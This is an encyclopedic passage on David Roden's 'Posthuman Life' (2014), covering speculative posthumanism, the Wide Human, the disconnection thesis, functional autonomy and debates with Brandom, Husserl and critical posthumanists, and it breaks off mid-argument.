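# David Roden's "Posthuman Life: Philosophy at the Edge of the Human" (2014)

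## What does the book claim, and how does it differ from other posthumanisms?

In *Posthuman Life: Philosophy at the Edge of the Human* (2014), the British philosopher David Roden argues that technology could produce agents that descend from humans but are no longer human. He calls this claim speculative posthumanism. He also argues that we cannot assume in advance that such agents would think or value as we do.

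Roden criticizes the debate over human enhancement, which, according to Routledge's description of *Posthuman Life*, "projects a human face onto an empty screen". Optimists expect technology to give people better lives and pessimists expect it to damage human nature, but both picture our successors as upgraded or degraded versions of ourselves.

When the book came out Roden held a fixed-term lectureship in philosophy at the Open University, where, according to Roden's *Curriculum Vitae*, he had taught since 2002. His doctorate, from Cardiff, was on the metaphysics of deconstruction, the method of reading that Jacques Derrida developed, and the book draws on French philosophy as readily as on English-language philosophy of mind. The print edition of *Posthuman Life* appeared under the Acumen imprint in September 2014 and Routledge issued the e-book that October, though some catalogues give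 2015. It runs to 220 pages, with an introduction and eight chapters:

1. *Humanism, Transhumanism and Posthumanism*: Roden defines the rival positions and separates ethical claims about enhancement from claims about what could exist.
2. *A Defence of Pre-Critical Posthumanism*: he answers critics who think posthumans are possible only if all humans share an essence that posthumans would lack.
3. *The Edge of the Human*: he examines whether Kant's philosophy and its successors, among them pragmatism and phenomenology (the study of experience from the inside), set limits on what any posthuman could be like.
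4. *Weird Tales: Anthropologically Unbounded Posthumanism*: he argues that these limits fail, partly because some of our own experience is opaque to us.
5. *The Disconnection Thesis*: he defines posthumans by their independence from the system of humans and their technologies.
6. *Functional Autonomy and Assemblage Theory*: he builds an account of agency that does not presuppose human psychology.
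7. *New Substantivism: A Theory of Technology*: he argues that techniques multiply one another's effects across domains, so that nobody controls where technology goes.
8. *The Ethics of Becoming Posthuman*: he argues that we could find out what posthuman lives are worth only by making posthumans or becoming them.

Kasper Raus, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reads it as a single argument leading up to the last three chapters, which he thinks are the strongest. He praises its conceptual clarity but warns that it demands considerable knowledge of phenomenology and metaphysics, especially where Roden discusses Martin Heidegger and Gilles Deleuze. L. A. Wilkinson, by contrast, calls the writing accessible and the book both original research and a primer, in a review for the library journal CHOICE quoted by Routledge. John Danaher of University College Cork, writing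 in 2015 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, considers the project valuable and finds Roden's definitions more illuminating than earlier attempts to sort out the same vocabulary.

### Four positions

Writers on the subject use "posthumanism" for views that have little in common. Humanism, in Danaher's summary of the book, is any view that privileges humans over other forms of life, usually because of some special faculty such as reason or autonomy. Transhumanism is the ethical view that improving human capacities with technology is good. Critical posthumanism is work in the humanities that disputes the picture of the human as a unified, rational and privileged subject, which critical posthumanists often trace to Descartes. Speculative posthumanism is Roden's own position.

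Roden counts transhumanism as a continuation of humanism because they share mostly the same ideal of a good human life, in which people develop their reason and creativity. Humanists cultivate these through education, and transhumanists want to use further tools. Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, mentions the drug modafinil, which people take to improve learning and working memory, and, more speculatively, implants that would connect the brain to computers.

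Roden (2018) reports in the Hungarian-language text *Humanizmus, transzhumanizmus és poszthumanizmus* that the critical posthumanists Neil Badmington and Katherine Hayles regard the hope of uploading minds to computers as a kind of hyperhumanism, because it revives Descartes's idea of a self independent of matter.

Transhumanists share humanist values, but the technologies they support may have results that don't fit those values. Roden's 2010 essay counts Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec as transhumanists, and both expect technology to produce intellects far beyond those of humans. A transhumanist who judges policies by personal autonomy may therefore help create beings to which the concept of autonomy does not apply.

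Roden also applies the word "humanism" more widely than most people would. The philosopher Reza Negarestani has proposed an "inhumanism" that identifies the human with the social rules of inference behind conceptual thought. Roden classed this as humanism too in a comment under Synthetic Zero's blog post *An excellent and compact outline of some differences between posthumanism and transhumanism* (2014), arguing that Negarestani generalises those rules from the human case, the only one we know.

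### A claim about what could exist

Roden has stated speculative posthumanism in two ways. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2012), he wrote that "descendants of current humans could cease to be human" and that this would happen "by virtue of a history of technical alteration". In *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018), he wrote that "there could be powerful nonhuman agents that arise through some human-instigated technological process", citing page 112 of the book.

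The 2012 wording fits a line of modified people more naturally than it fits a machine, which was never a person. Roden therefore stretched "descent" to cover artificial intelligences, synthetic organisms and uploaded minds. Under the later wording, an origin in something humans started is enough, but the resulting beings must be powerful agents.

Under either wording, the claim is about possibility. The 2012 essay describes it as the claim that a future of this general type is metaphysically and technically possible. Someone can accept that and still think posthumans would be a catastrophe. Roden adds that there may be no standpoint from which to compare human and posthuman lives, so he does not commit himself to one being better than the other. He thinks the claim has ethical consequences, but he wants to base the ethics on an account of what posthumans could be and what we could know about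 them.

In the 2012 essay, Roden begins his case for speculative posthumanism with the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that once people or machines could build minds more intelligent than their own, those minds would build still more intelligent ones, leading to a runaway growth in intelligence. Roden's position requires only some technical route to a significantly nonhuman form of life, with or without runaway intelligence. He argues that natural selection has already produced new forms of life, including humans, and that nothing about the present period suggests such novelty has ended. This makes it seem rash to deny speculative posthumanism outright, but it does not identify any technology that could produce such life. Roden says in the same essay that the only sure proof of a technology's feasibility is a working model.

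### Why "alteration" and not "enhancement"

In 2010 Roden still called the process that leads to posthumans an "augmentation history". In the abstract of a paper on the singularity, Roden (2011) explained that he avoided such words because a neutral term does not presuppose a common measure of human and posthuman capacities. We can call a change an enhancement only if we can say that there is more of something afterwards than before.

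The 2012 essay considers an objection drawn from the bioethicist Allen Buchanan, who points out that "enhancement" carries only a limited value judgement. An enhanced capacity works more effectively, but its owner is not necessarily better off. On that reading, defining the posthuman in terms of enhanced capacities would not beg the ethical question. Roden has in mind the transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a central capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human could attain without new technology. Bostrom's candidates are healthy lifespan, cognition and emotional dispositions.

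Roden grants that this definition is not heavily loaded, but he objects that it leaves out some conceivable routes to posthumanity and gives two examples.

One counterexample is the Borg, from the television series *Star Trek*. The Borg Collective has formidable cognitive and technical powers, which emerge from a network of "drones", but it suppresses each drone's capacity for reflection and agency, capacities that Bostrom expects to flourish in a posthuman. The counterexample is not decisive, because Bostrom requires only one greatly exceeded capacity. The Collective as a whole therefore arguably qualifies, although the drones, who used to be people, do not. Whether the Borg count as posthuman depends on whether we take the "being" to be the Collective or the drone, and a test based only on gains does not account for losses on this scale.

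Thinkers without language make more trouble for Bostrom. Roden only sketches them in the 2012 essay. His fuller account, in the 2010 essay, begins with an argument of Donald Davidson's. Davidson held that to believe that Lima is the capital of Peru, I must understand that I could be mistaken. That requires being able to weigh my beliefs against other people's, which in turn requires a public language in which one sentence can contain another, as in "John believes that Lima is the capital of Peru". If Davidson is right, propositional attitudes (beliefs, desires and other states whose content a sentence can express) depend on language and would eventually disappear without it.

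Roden then imagines what might replace language: a shared virtual reality in which people think together using continuously varying images. A language needs symbols that its users can reliably tell apart. In this medium the slightest variation in an image could carry meaning, so it would have no separate symbols and would not be a language. It might still support sophisticated thought. The computer scientist Brian MacLennan has argued that such continuous systems could have analogues of grammar, and that one image could represent a program for transforming other images. People who came to think entirely in this medium would have lost a capacity that may be common to all human cultures and gained one that we have no concept for.

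It is unclear whether Bostrom's test would count them as posthuman. A defender could say that thinking in images is still cognition, and that these people are far better at it than we are. But calling them better requires a scale that measures both kinds of thought, and Roden declines to assume that one exists. He admits that the scenario rests on disputed theories in cognitive science, anthropology and the theory of computation, any of which may be false. This weakens the argument only to a limited extent, because a general definition of the posthuman should be able to classify a coherent case even if nobody could ever build it.

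Because "alteration" is a neutral word, a process that left our descendants with far less than normal human abilities might count as making posthumans. Roden replied in 2012 that such beings would be unlikely to manage outside the human system, which his account requires of posthumans, though he did not rule this out entirely. The later formulation seems to include the word "powerful" for a similar reason.

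### The quarrel with critical posthumanism

Roden's speculative posthumanism, like critical posthumanism, rejects human-centred thinking. In *Post-singularity entities in film and tv*, Roden (2015) explains that critical posthumanists attack such thinking across modern philosophy and intellectual life, while speculative posthumanists attack it in our thinking about the long-run effects of technology. Rick Searle, reviewing the book in Utopia or Dystopia's *The King of Weird Futures*, sees Roden as more ambitious, because critical posthumanists stop at scepticism about the human subject and Roden goes on to ask what other kinds of experience, reasoning and morality might be like.

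Many critical posthumanists distrust that step. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* (2026), Stefan Herbrechter, a member of the Critical Posthumanism Network, distinguishes talk about "the posthuman", a figure supposed to come after the human, from a discourse that comes after *humanism* and continues to criticise it. He says popular accounts treat the posthuman purely as a figure that will supplant the human, usually through technology and supposedly inevitably. He calls this understanding facile and says it is properly called transhumanism. For Herbrechter, figures such as the cyborg are projections of human desires and anxieties, useful mainly for showing that people disagree about what it means to be human.

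Herbrechter does not name Roden, and the description only partly fits him. Roden makes no predictions, so the charge of inevitability does not apply to him. He also rejected the transhumanist label in 2018, calling the confusion "an egregious mistake." But he does use "posthuman" literally, for a kind of being that might one day exist, and on this he and Herbrechter disagree.

Roden had already answered an older form of the objection in his 2010 essay. Hayles argues that technology has shaped the human species all along, rather than serving a human nature that was already complete. The philosopher Andy Clark holds that our minds extend into our tools, so that when I do a long calculation on paper, the marks on the page are part of my thinking. Both conclude that there is no pure humanity for a posthuman to leave behind, and Clark says outright that anyone who appreciates this will stop believing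 in a posthuman future.

Roden accepts the critics' premises but denies that their conclusion follows. A mind spread over brain, body and notebook can still deliberate and answer for its reasons, so the critics have not eliminated the ordinary human subject. Humans may also share ways of thinking that set them apart from other creatures, even if these come from a history with tools and language rather than from a timeless essence. Further technology could also undo what earlier technology helped to make. Roden concludes that the critics have shown that nobody can describe the posthuman in advance, but not that posthumans are impossible.

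This works as a reply to Clark, because a long history of merging with tools does not guarantee that every future merger will leave us human. It is a weaker reply to Herbrechter, who also doubts that such futures deserve so much of our attention while corporations and investors are steering existing technologies. But Herbrechter concedes something close to Roden's point. He writes that posthumanists who embrace the idea that technology made us human score "a bit of an own goal", because they can then hardly tell transhumanists why the process should stop here.

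## What would make a being posthuman?

Critics such as Hayles and Clark argue that humans have never existed apart from their tools, and Roden builds this point into his definition. On his account, being human means belonging to a system of people and their technologies. A posthuman is something that has left that system and can act without it.

### The Wide Human

Roden uses "human" in two senses. A narrow human is a member of the biological species *Homo sapiens*. The Wide Human is the interdependent system of humans, tools, institutions, languages and domestic animals. In the 2012 essay, Roden counts something as a wide human as long as it depends on this system to keep functioning and contributes to it in some way. Wide humans therefore include people and toothbrushes, as well as pet pigs, an example from Roden's 2018 paper.

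Cities and financial markets need people to run them, as an animal needs its vital organs. People in turn need numerals and routines such as long division to calculate with large numbers, because our inborn number sense doesn't extend to them.

Roden's 2012 essay also argues from history. The invention of dairy farming favoured people whose genes let them digest milk as adults, so the first herders altered their descendants' bodies without meaning to. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon proposes that language had a similar effect. In his account, once our ancestors began using symbols, those who learned them easily had an advantage, and human brains adapted to symbol use.

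### Descent and disconnection

Roden's name for descent in his stretched sense is wide descent, and his 2012 definition of it has two parts. An entity is a wide human descendant if it results from a technically mediated process, and the cause of that process is either:

- a part of the Wide Human, which may be biological, technological or a mixture; or
- another wide human descendant.

The second part makes the definition recursive. Suppose engineers build a machine, which designs a second machine, which designs a third. The engineers belong to the Wide Human, so the first machine is a wide human descendant. The second part then covers the other two and any that follow, even if no human has heard of them.

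This excludes very little. A toothbrush is a wide human descendant, because people make it in factories. The definition of a posthuman has to be much more selective. In the 2012 essay, a wide human descendant is posthuman if and only if:

1. it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration; or
2. it is a wide descendant of such a being.

Roden calls this the disconnection thesis. Disconnection occurs when a technically altered part of the Wide Human (WH) becomes able to act outside it. Clause 2 covers beings that never belonged to the human system and so could not leave it, such as a machine built by machines that had already disconnected. The book's version of this clause, as Searle quotes it, adds the words "outside WH". Without them, a lamp that posthumans made and sold to us would count as posthuman even while we were using it.

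Roden's earlier extended abstract, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, used "disconnection thesis" for the possibility that humans could not understand or evaluate posthuman lives. By 2012 he had dropped this from the definition, so a disconnected being might be baffling or quite easy to get along with.

A toothbrush belongs to the Wide Human because it has no use apart from cleaning our teeth. A pet normally belongs to it too. A dog that ran off and lived wild would have left the Wide Human, or nearly left it, but it would not be posthuman, because no technical alteration gave it the power to leave.

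A discarded phone is a harder case because it serves no human purpose and needs nothing from us to remain in a landfill. If losing its human use were enough to make something posthuman, every wreck and ruin would qualify. Roden explains in the 2018 paper that he restricts disconnection to agents to avoid this result.

An uploaded mind would no longer be narrowly human, but it would still be a wide human if it did useful work and needed people to keep its power on. It could outlive and outthink all of us, and so pass Bostrom's test of greatly exceeding some central human capacity, without being posthuman in Roden's sense.

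The same reasoning applies to artificial intelligence. In 2012 Roden wrote that current types of AI could not follow an independent career, because they depended on humans to build and maintain them and on human artefacts for power. AI is still dependent in 2026. Ajeya Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) describes an AI population able to survive and grow without humans as a future milestone, plausibly five to ten years away.

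### Doing without a human essence

Some critics think speculative posthumanism needs anthropological essentialism, the view that some set of properties is necessary for being human. As Raus presents their argument, posthumans can differ from us only if there is an "us" to differ from, which requires a property that all humans have and all posthumans lack. The critics conclude that since there is probably no such property, the idea of a posthuman fails.

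Roden replies in the book that these critics make the essentialist assumption themselves, by supposing that biological categories can differ significantly only if they differ in essence. Raus finds this convincing, and it does answer the argument as stated. For example, French descends from Latin and is no longer Latin, and we can say so without identifying a feature that every form of Latin had and every form of French lacks.

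Roden points out in the 2012 essay that if essentialism about humans were true, we could identify each route to posthumanity by the essential property it removed, and judge the route by that loss. If humans were necessarily moral persons, for example, beings that had lost the capacity to deliberate would be posthuman, and we would know what had gone wrong.

Roden gives up the convenience of appealing to essences because they seem to play no part in our best scientific explanations of how living things, technologies and societies came about. Natural selection, for example, produces new forms of life by amplifying some differences between individual organisms and suppressing others, without any higher principle imposing their form.

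Roden takes the general picture from the philosopher Manuel DeLanda's "flat ontology". An ontology is an account of what exists. In a hierarchical ontology, general types such as species have a different standing from the organisms that belong to them. A flat ontology contains only individuals of different sizes, such as cells and cities. Roden (2011) explains in *Flat Ontology II* that a thing's powers then come from interactions among particular things, never from a privileged being such as a god or a species essence. Natural things have no priority over artificial ones.

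Biological species are the model. DeLanda sides with philosophers who regard a species as an individual, a population spread across space and time with each organism as a part. The biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished sexually reproducing species by their reproductive isolation. Members breed with one another and not with outsiders, which limits gene flow and keeps the populations distinct. Members need not share any one trait, and, as Roden noted in 2010, Darwinian evolution requires that they vary.

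Roden gives the Wide Human the same standing as a species, so a being is human in the wide sense by being part of it, not by fitting a description. He can therefore say that a trait separates humans from other creatures without making it essential to being human. In the 2012 essay, he says the capacity for beliefs that can be expressed in sentences works like a filter, keeping nonhumans out of human society much as incompatible sexual organs keep species apart. A newborn baby has no such beliefs yet but is plainly part of the human system.

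The argument from science is stronger for living things than for nature as a whole. Every atom of gold has 79 protons, and chemists use that fact to explain how gold behaves, so it looks very much like an essence. But Roden needs only the biological and social cases, and the disconnection thesis would still hold even if he were wrong about those. He says in the 2012 essay that the thesis makes references to a human essence unnecessary but does not rule one out. In the 2018 paper he gives the more modest reason that if there is a human essence, nobody knows what it is.

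### Why not simply ask who can breed with whom?

Roden's 2012 essay discusses a proposal by the bioethicist Nicholas Agar, who applies Mayr's concept of species directly. On Agar's view, posthumans would arise if and only if radical enhancement created reproductive barriers between enhanced people and everyone else. This proposal also does not assume a human essence, and it uses a concept that biologists already understand.

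Roden objects that Mayr's species concept comes from an evolutionary past that may be a poor guide to a technological future. Laboratories can already move genes across species boundaries. If this became as routine as sex, two groups that could not interbreed might still exchange genes, and the reproductive barrier would do little to keep them distinct. The concept also does not apply to things that do not reproduce sexually, including artificial intelligences and uploaded minds. Roden thinks Agar gives natural sources of order an importance they do not have in a flat ontology.

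The point about sexless beings rules out Agar's proposal as a single definition for everything that might succeed us. It has less force against the proposal as an account of enhanced *people*, for whom reproductive barriers could still matter a good deal. Roden accepts Mayr's concept for the narrow human, but for the Wide Human he keeps only the idea of a population splitting off from its parent population.

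### Assemblages

Nothing could disconnect from the Wide Human if humans and their tools existed only through their membership of it. Roden calls the Wide Human an assemblage, DeLanda's term for a whole that has powers none of its parts has alone, but whose parts can be detached and continue to exist. This applies even to parts the whole needs. An animal dies without its heart, yet a surgeon can transplant the heart into another animal.

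Roden saw a problem here in the 2011 post, before he wrote the book. An assemblage has to be more than a heap, so its powers must be more than the sum of what its parts do. But such powers may be possible only if the parts are not really separate from the whole, and then it is hard to see how the parts could leave it and work elsewhere.

Roden accepts that a thing may change as it leaves the Wide Human. Naomi Nemura (2023), in *ポストヒューマン状況に立ち現れた＜倫理＞*, a Japanese-language article on the book's ethics, reports that Roden treats disconnection as an event from which stable properties gradually emerge. It leaves open what the posthumans will be like and what will become of the humans involved. He even regards it as a case of becoming without a single subject that becomes. This fits badly with a definition on which a particular thing has ceased to belong to the Wide Human, because we need to be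 able to trace that thing even if it changes a great deal as it leaves.

### Agents without human psychology

Roden restricts disconnection to agents, which rules out the discarded phone, but he then has to say what an agent is. He relies on functional autonomy, a system's capacity to maintain itself by using its surroundings and by becoming useful to other things. He avoids requiring agents to reason and answer for their actions as people do, because that would assume that posthumans resemble us.

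Nemura sets out the book's account in five steps:

1. An autonomous system has functions, which are the interdependent processes it needs in order to exist at a given time.
2. Whatever a function needs in order to occur is a *value* for that function.
3. When the system produces a function, it thereby selects that function's values.
4. The system acquires further functions by producing something that is also of value to other autonomous systems.
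5. An autonomous system that selects values and acquires functions is functionally autonomous.

A honeybee, for example, feeds on nectar, which is therefore a value for it, and carries pollen, which makes it useful to plants. The word "interdependent" in step 1 keeps the account from applying to everything in the environment. A plant needs sunlight for photosynthesis, but the sun's nuclear reactions do not depend on the plant, so they are not among the plant's functions.

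None of these steps refers to beliefs, plans or a sense of self. "Value" here means a real dependence between a process and its conditions, whether or not anyone appreciates it. Aristotle also explained organs by what they do for the living thing, but in Roden's account purposes belong to the particular system rather than coming from a fixed form, and nobody needs to have intended them. According to Nemura, Roden concludes that a posthuman could be a living agent without being a person in Locke's or Kant's sense.

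Step 4 causes a problem if we read the list as a strict definition. A machine that left Earth, repaired itself indefinitely, lived on starlight and was of no use to anyone would be completely disconnected from humanity, yet it would not count as functionally autonomous. Roden could avoid this by saying that usefulness to others increases autonomy but is not required for it. The 2012 essay has a related problem because it refers to a capacity for independent functioning *and replication*, which would exclude a solitary machine that never copied itself.

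Raus complains instead that the chapter says too little about the difference between agents and moral agents. We do not blame a honeybee for what it does, and a posthuman could likewise satisfy all five steps without being able to recognise an obligation. This does not undermine Roden's definition, since he never meant functional autonomy to confer responsibility. But "agent" normally suggests somebody we can hold to account, so a reader who forgets Roden's special sense may think he has shown that posthumans could join a moral community.

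Raus also takes Roden to hold a rationalist view of morality, on which posthumans who reflected better than we do would be more moral, and objects that this view neglects motivation and emotion. It is doubtful that Roden holds it. Raus cites a description of autonomous beings on page 125, but according to Nemura, Roden is distinguishing his agents from Kantian persons in that part of the book. The five steps don't settle whether we could *wrong* a functionally autonomous being that felt nothing.

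### Change without departure

Searle doubts that radical change will come from disconnection. He compares disconnection to the isolation of animals on an island, which can quickly produce new forms, as Darwin realised in the Galápagos. But technology now develops rapidly across the world, so Searle expects anything truly disruptive to come from within the Wide Human, which has the leverage to turn a disruption into a transformation. He thinks the Cambrian explosion, the burst of evolution that produced many new animal forms, is a better comparison.

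This doesn't work as a criticism of the definition. Roden says in the 2012 essay that leaving the Wide Human implies nothing about a being's intrinsic properties, so he isn't committed to saying that disconnected beings will be the strangest ones. Disconnection also doesn't require geographical isolation, since a network of machines could develop and become independent in the middle of a city.

Searle's objection does limit the use of the disconnection thesis, which is a good way to ask whether our successors would still need us but a poor measure of how different from us they would be. Suppose that over three centuries everyone came to think in the shared virtual images that Roden imagined in his 2010 essay. The Wide Human would have changed almost beyond recognition, but there would be no posthumans, because no part of it would have split off. Now suppose instead that half the population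 kept language and the two groups could no longer live together. The image-thinkers might then be posthuman, although their minds would be the same as in the first case. Roden accepted something close to this in 2010, when he wrote that their status would depend on what political and personal engagement remained possible with people outside the shared medium.

### How much independence is enough?

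In the 2012 essay, Roden says disconnection may happen gradually and may remain partial, as when some of the image-thinkers keep a vestigial ability to talk to ordinary humans. Yet his definition has the form "if and only if", which seems to require a yes-or-no answer.

A distinction can be sound even if its boundary is vague. Species usually separate gradually, and biologists still recognize them. But biologists know to look at how far two populations still exchange genes. Roden's test for belonging to the Wide Human combines dependence with contribution, and something can have one without the other. Rats in a city's sewers depend on the human system but contribute little or nothing to it, and the same would be true of a computer program that lived as a parasite on our servers. The program would fail the test for being a wide human without being independent.

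The 2012 definition also seems to admit very simple organisms. A bacterium maintains itself and uses its surroundings, so one that engineers altered to live in the wild would seem to qualify if it escaped and flourished. Roden could exclude it, because his later formulation requires posthumans to be powerful and, in Nemura's account, the book presents disconnection as a relation between assemblages with a very high degree of functional autonomy. Either requirement needs a threshold between the bacterium and us, and Roden does not supply one. By 2018 he was saying that the thesis has no criteria for determining when a disconnection has occurred.

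## Must posthuman minds resemble ours?

Roden defines posthumans as agents, so he needs some account of agency. Many philosophers think that an agent must reason, speak or experience the world roughly as we do. If they are right, we can know even before any posthumans exist that their minds would resemble ours in at least one of these ways.

In the book Roden calls this position bounded posthumanism: the view that any posthuman agent must share certain features of human agency. Unbounded posthumanism is the denial that we can know this in advance. In *On Reason and Spectral Machines* (2017), a paper on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, Roden restates the book's version of the bounded argument:

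1. All agents satisfy certain constraints on thought and action.
2. Any agent that knows it is an agent can correctly infer that these constraints apply to all agents.
3. Humans know that they are agents.
4. Humans can therefore correctly infer that all agents satisfy the constraints.
5. Posthumans would be agents.

It follows that we can know posthumans would satisfy the constraints too, whatever their bodies were like. But the argument would fail if step 2 were false, and step 2 would be false even if all agents were alike, as long as none could learn this by reflecting on its own case. So Roden doesn't have to show that posthumans would be strange, or even that there are no constraints. Posthumans might turn out to be sociable and talkative, but we would have to find that out by making some or becoming posthuman ourselves.

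### The case for a shared mind

Roden's example of a Kantian is Daryl Wennemann, who wrote *Posthuman Personhood* (2013). Wennemann holds that an agent must be able to justify its actions with reasons, and to view itself and its world as a member of a community with shared norms. A robot might meet these conditions, so he doesn't require agents to be biological. But anything that could not meet them would not be an agent, so posthumans would have to be social and probably linguistic. This view is attractive because it distinguishes agents from things that merely have effects, such as landslides.

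Davidson's argument that belief requires language leads to a similar conclusion. We say that a dog knows its master is home. If its master is also the president of the bank, does the dog know that the president of the bank is home? Davidson thought we have no real idea how to settle such questions for a creature that doesn't speak. Without language, we lose the distinctions that make something one thought rather than another.

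Brandom built a much larger theory on this idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He begins with Daniel Dennett, who holds that a thing has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have. By this test, a frog catching flies and a robot running a maze both have beliefs. Brandom objects that in such cases the observer supplies the meaning. He concludes that some creatures must have thoughts whose meaning does not come from an observer, because otherwise no observer would have any meaning to supply.

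Brandom's candidates are creatures that hold one another responsible for having reasons for what they say. When one of them makes an assertion, the others keep track of what she is now committed to and entitled to say. A woman who sees Spider-Man climbing a skyscraper is entitled to say so, but she isn't entitled to say that Peter Parker is climbing it until she learns that they are the same man. For Brandom, the meaning of a claim consists in what it permits and requires a speaker to say or do, and creatures can keep track of this only in a structured language. A parrot that squawks "red" at red things has not committed itself to their being coloured.

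Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, started from experience instead. When I hear a melody, I hear each note as following the ones before it. I could not do this if each moment of my experience were separate from the others. Similarly, I see different sides of a table at different times, and I take the table to be real because I experience it as one thing throughout. Husserl concluded that no one could experience objects without time-consciousness, and that we can describe its structure by careful reflection, without the sciences. If he is right, any posthuman that experiences a world of objects would experience time in a way we could recognise.

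### Experience that we cannot describe

Roden answers Husserl with the idea of dark phenomenology, which refers to parts of experience that affect us even though having them gives us little or no understanding of what they are. Chapter 4 relies on this idea, and Roden's *Nature's Dark Domain* (2013) contains the evidence for it.

People can discriminate over a thousand differences of frequency across the range of hearing, but they can name or classify far fewer. They can hear a very fine difference between two tones played together, but cannot reliably categorise the same tones played one after the other. When identifying intervals, even trained musicians often overlook mistunings about as large as the smallest difference a listener can detect. The gap is wider for colour, where people can discriminate about ten million differences but have only some thirty colour words. The colour figures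 are weaker evidence than the pitch tests, though, because I may lack a word for a shade and still recognise it tomorrow. Roden needs differences that we notice but cannot remember, because if we cannot recognise a shade when it returns, we cannot check a description of it by looking inward.

The philosopher Alva Noë answers that perceiving something means grasping how it would look if we moved, and that we can form concepts of even the finest shades, because we can always think of "all blues lighter than the blue I currently see". Roden replies that this assumes the finest shades are ordered like the coarse ones, which experience alone cannot confirm.

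He adds that many sounds don't fall on any simple scale. He asks us to compare eight seconds of *Concret PH*, a piece by Iannis Xenakis, with a loop that repeats its first second eight times. He suspects that most listeners could tell them apart. He thinks they would notice that the loop lacked something, but couldn't recognise the missing structure elsewhere in the piece. This is plausible, though he reports no experiment.

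A phenomenologist could accept all this and treat very fine shades as a minor exception. Time is harder to set aside, because on Husserl's view it structures all our experience of objects. Roden's argument about time in the 2018 paper goes roughly like this:

1. Phenomenologists say that lived time gives us a world of objects because it has a certain structure, which includes being a continuous flow.
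2. Time seems continuous, but to know that it is we would have to analyse it at ever finer grains.
3. Our attention and memory are not up to this, just as they are not up to remembering very fine differences of colour.
4. Having experience therefore does not tell us whether it has this structure, let alone whether every subject must share it.

A follower of Husserl might reply that we can infer the continuity without observing it, because we hear melodies and could not hear them without it. But then continuity is a hypothesis, and Roden thinks we should judge it like any other, by its simplicity and its fit with the rest of science. In *Evan Thompson on Dark Phenomena* (2014), he calls claims about the necessary conditions of thought and agency "fodder for empirical defeat". The best theory of the mind could still imply that every subject needs something like our sense of time, but we would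 not have learned this by reflection alone.

In the 2012 essay, Roden cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who argues that our sense of being a self depends on having senses and muscles that all belong to one body. A posthuman made of many separate moving units might have experiences with no self at the centre. We may be unable to imagine this, but that could reflect how human minds work rather than what experience must be like.

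In a passage from *Discognition* that a blogger posted in 2017, the critic Steven Shaviro finds Roden's account of dark phenomenology compelling but doubts his conclusion that we can study the dark parts of experience only from outside, with the methods of the sciences. In a 2016 post called *Posthuman*, Roden admitted hesitating between a "thin" reading, on which darkness is only a limit on what we know, and a "thick" one, on which part of experience eludes theory in principle. His reply to Husserl needs only the thin reading. By 2020 he was saying that dark phenomenology allows for a scientific account of experience but doesn't guarantee one.

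### The missing interpreter

Brandom doesn't rely on introspection, so the argument from dark phenomenology doesn't apply to his view. Roden instead asks what makes it true that a creature is following one norm rather than another.

Brandom denies that norms are facts of nature or simply patterns in what people do. Any finite stretch of behaviour fits many patterns. In an example from Saul Kripke, someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", a function that gives the same answers as addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Brandom doesn't think it helps to ask what answers the person is disposed to give, because they might be disposed to make mistakes.

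Brandom proposes that creatures create norms by treating one another's actions as correct or incorrect. A ticket-taker who admits people with tickets thereby makes the ticket an entitlement to enter. Since language must have had a natural origin, Brandom wants such practices to be possible among creatures that cannot yet speak. But Dennett and the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi object that the earlier problem returns. Hattiangadi imagines Emma, who has no language yet, kicking John when he points at something and says "That's red". Her kick fits any number of rules that John might have broken. If we say that Emma knows which rule she is enforcing, we have already given her the kind of thought that Brandom was trying to explain.

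Roden thinks the most plausible solution is to say that behaviour follows a norm if a competent interpreter would judge that it does. He then uses this to argue against the bounded view. If agency depends on norms, and norms depend on an interpreter's judgement, the theory has not explained what makes the interpreter itself a thinking agent. He makes the same objection in the book, where he argues that we cannot say what makes behaviour interpretable until we know what kind of thing could interpret it. Without an account of the interpreter, we cannot say that every agent must be a language-user like us.

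This shows that Brandom's theory is incomplete, not that it is false. Perhaps only speakers can think, and we don't know how speech began. But the bounded posthumanist claims to *know* that posthumans would have to be speakers, and an incomplete theory is poor support for that claim.

Brandom may not need the interpreter. Roden mentions in a footnote that John Heil and C. B. Martin defend a more robust notion of a disposition, on which I can be disposed to add even when something interferes and I get the sum wrong. If they are right, rules could have a basis in nature. But that basis would lie in individuals, so it would no longer be obvious that following a rule requires a community, and the bounded view would still lose much of its support.

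Some philosophers have tried to develop the rationalist side further. *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020), a blog post prompted by Roden's criticism, suggests that parts of Brandom's later work on Hegel can be read as an attempt to answer the problem. Ray Brassier holds that acknowledging a rule requires a mechanism that recognises when the rule applies, but does not require a conscious self. In *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom* (2019), Roden objects that Brassier struggles to explain how rules relate to the natural regularities beneath them, so Brassier too arguably depends on an interpreter he cannot account for.

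Negarestani's inhumanism offers a different defence. In *The Labor of the Inhuman* (e-flux, 2014), he argues that anyone committed to humanity must follow reason even where it transforms humanity almost beyond recognition. Rationalists can therefore accept posthumans who are extremely unlike us, provided they still answer to reasons. This makes the bounded view much less parochial, but it doesn't explain where the norms of reasoning come from. Negarestani elaborated his account of intelligence in *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018). In 2020, Roden expressed great admiration for the book but maintained that this approach inherits Brandom's difficulty.

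### An agent without beliefs or desires

Roden also tries to describe an agent that the bounded view would exclude. This "hyperplastic" agent can change its own structure as finely as it likes without losing the ability to do so. It appears in the book, but Roden gives the full argument in *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability* (2015).

He borrows his main premise from Davidson, who held that every mental event is also a physical event but that no strict laws connect the two kinds of description. We attribute beliefs to people by making the best overall sense of them, and we can always revise one attribution in the light of others. No physical description settles the matter for us. Roden then argues:

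1. A hyperplastic agent alters itself by making physical changes.
2. Since no laws link the physical to the mental, it cannot reliably infer what it will believe or want after a change.
3. Its past is no guide either, because rough generalisations about minds hold only while the underlying design stays fairly constant.
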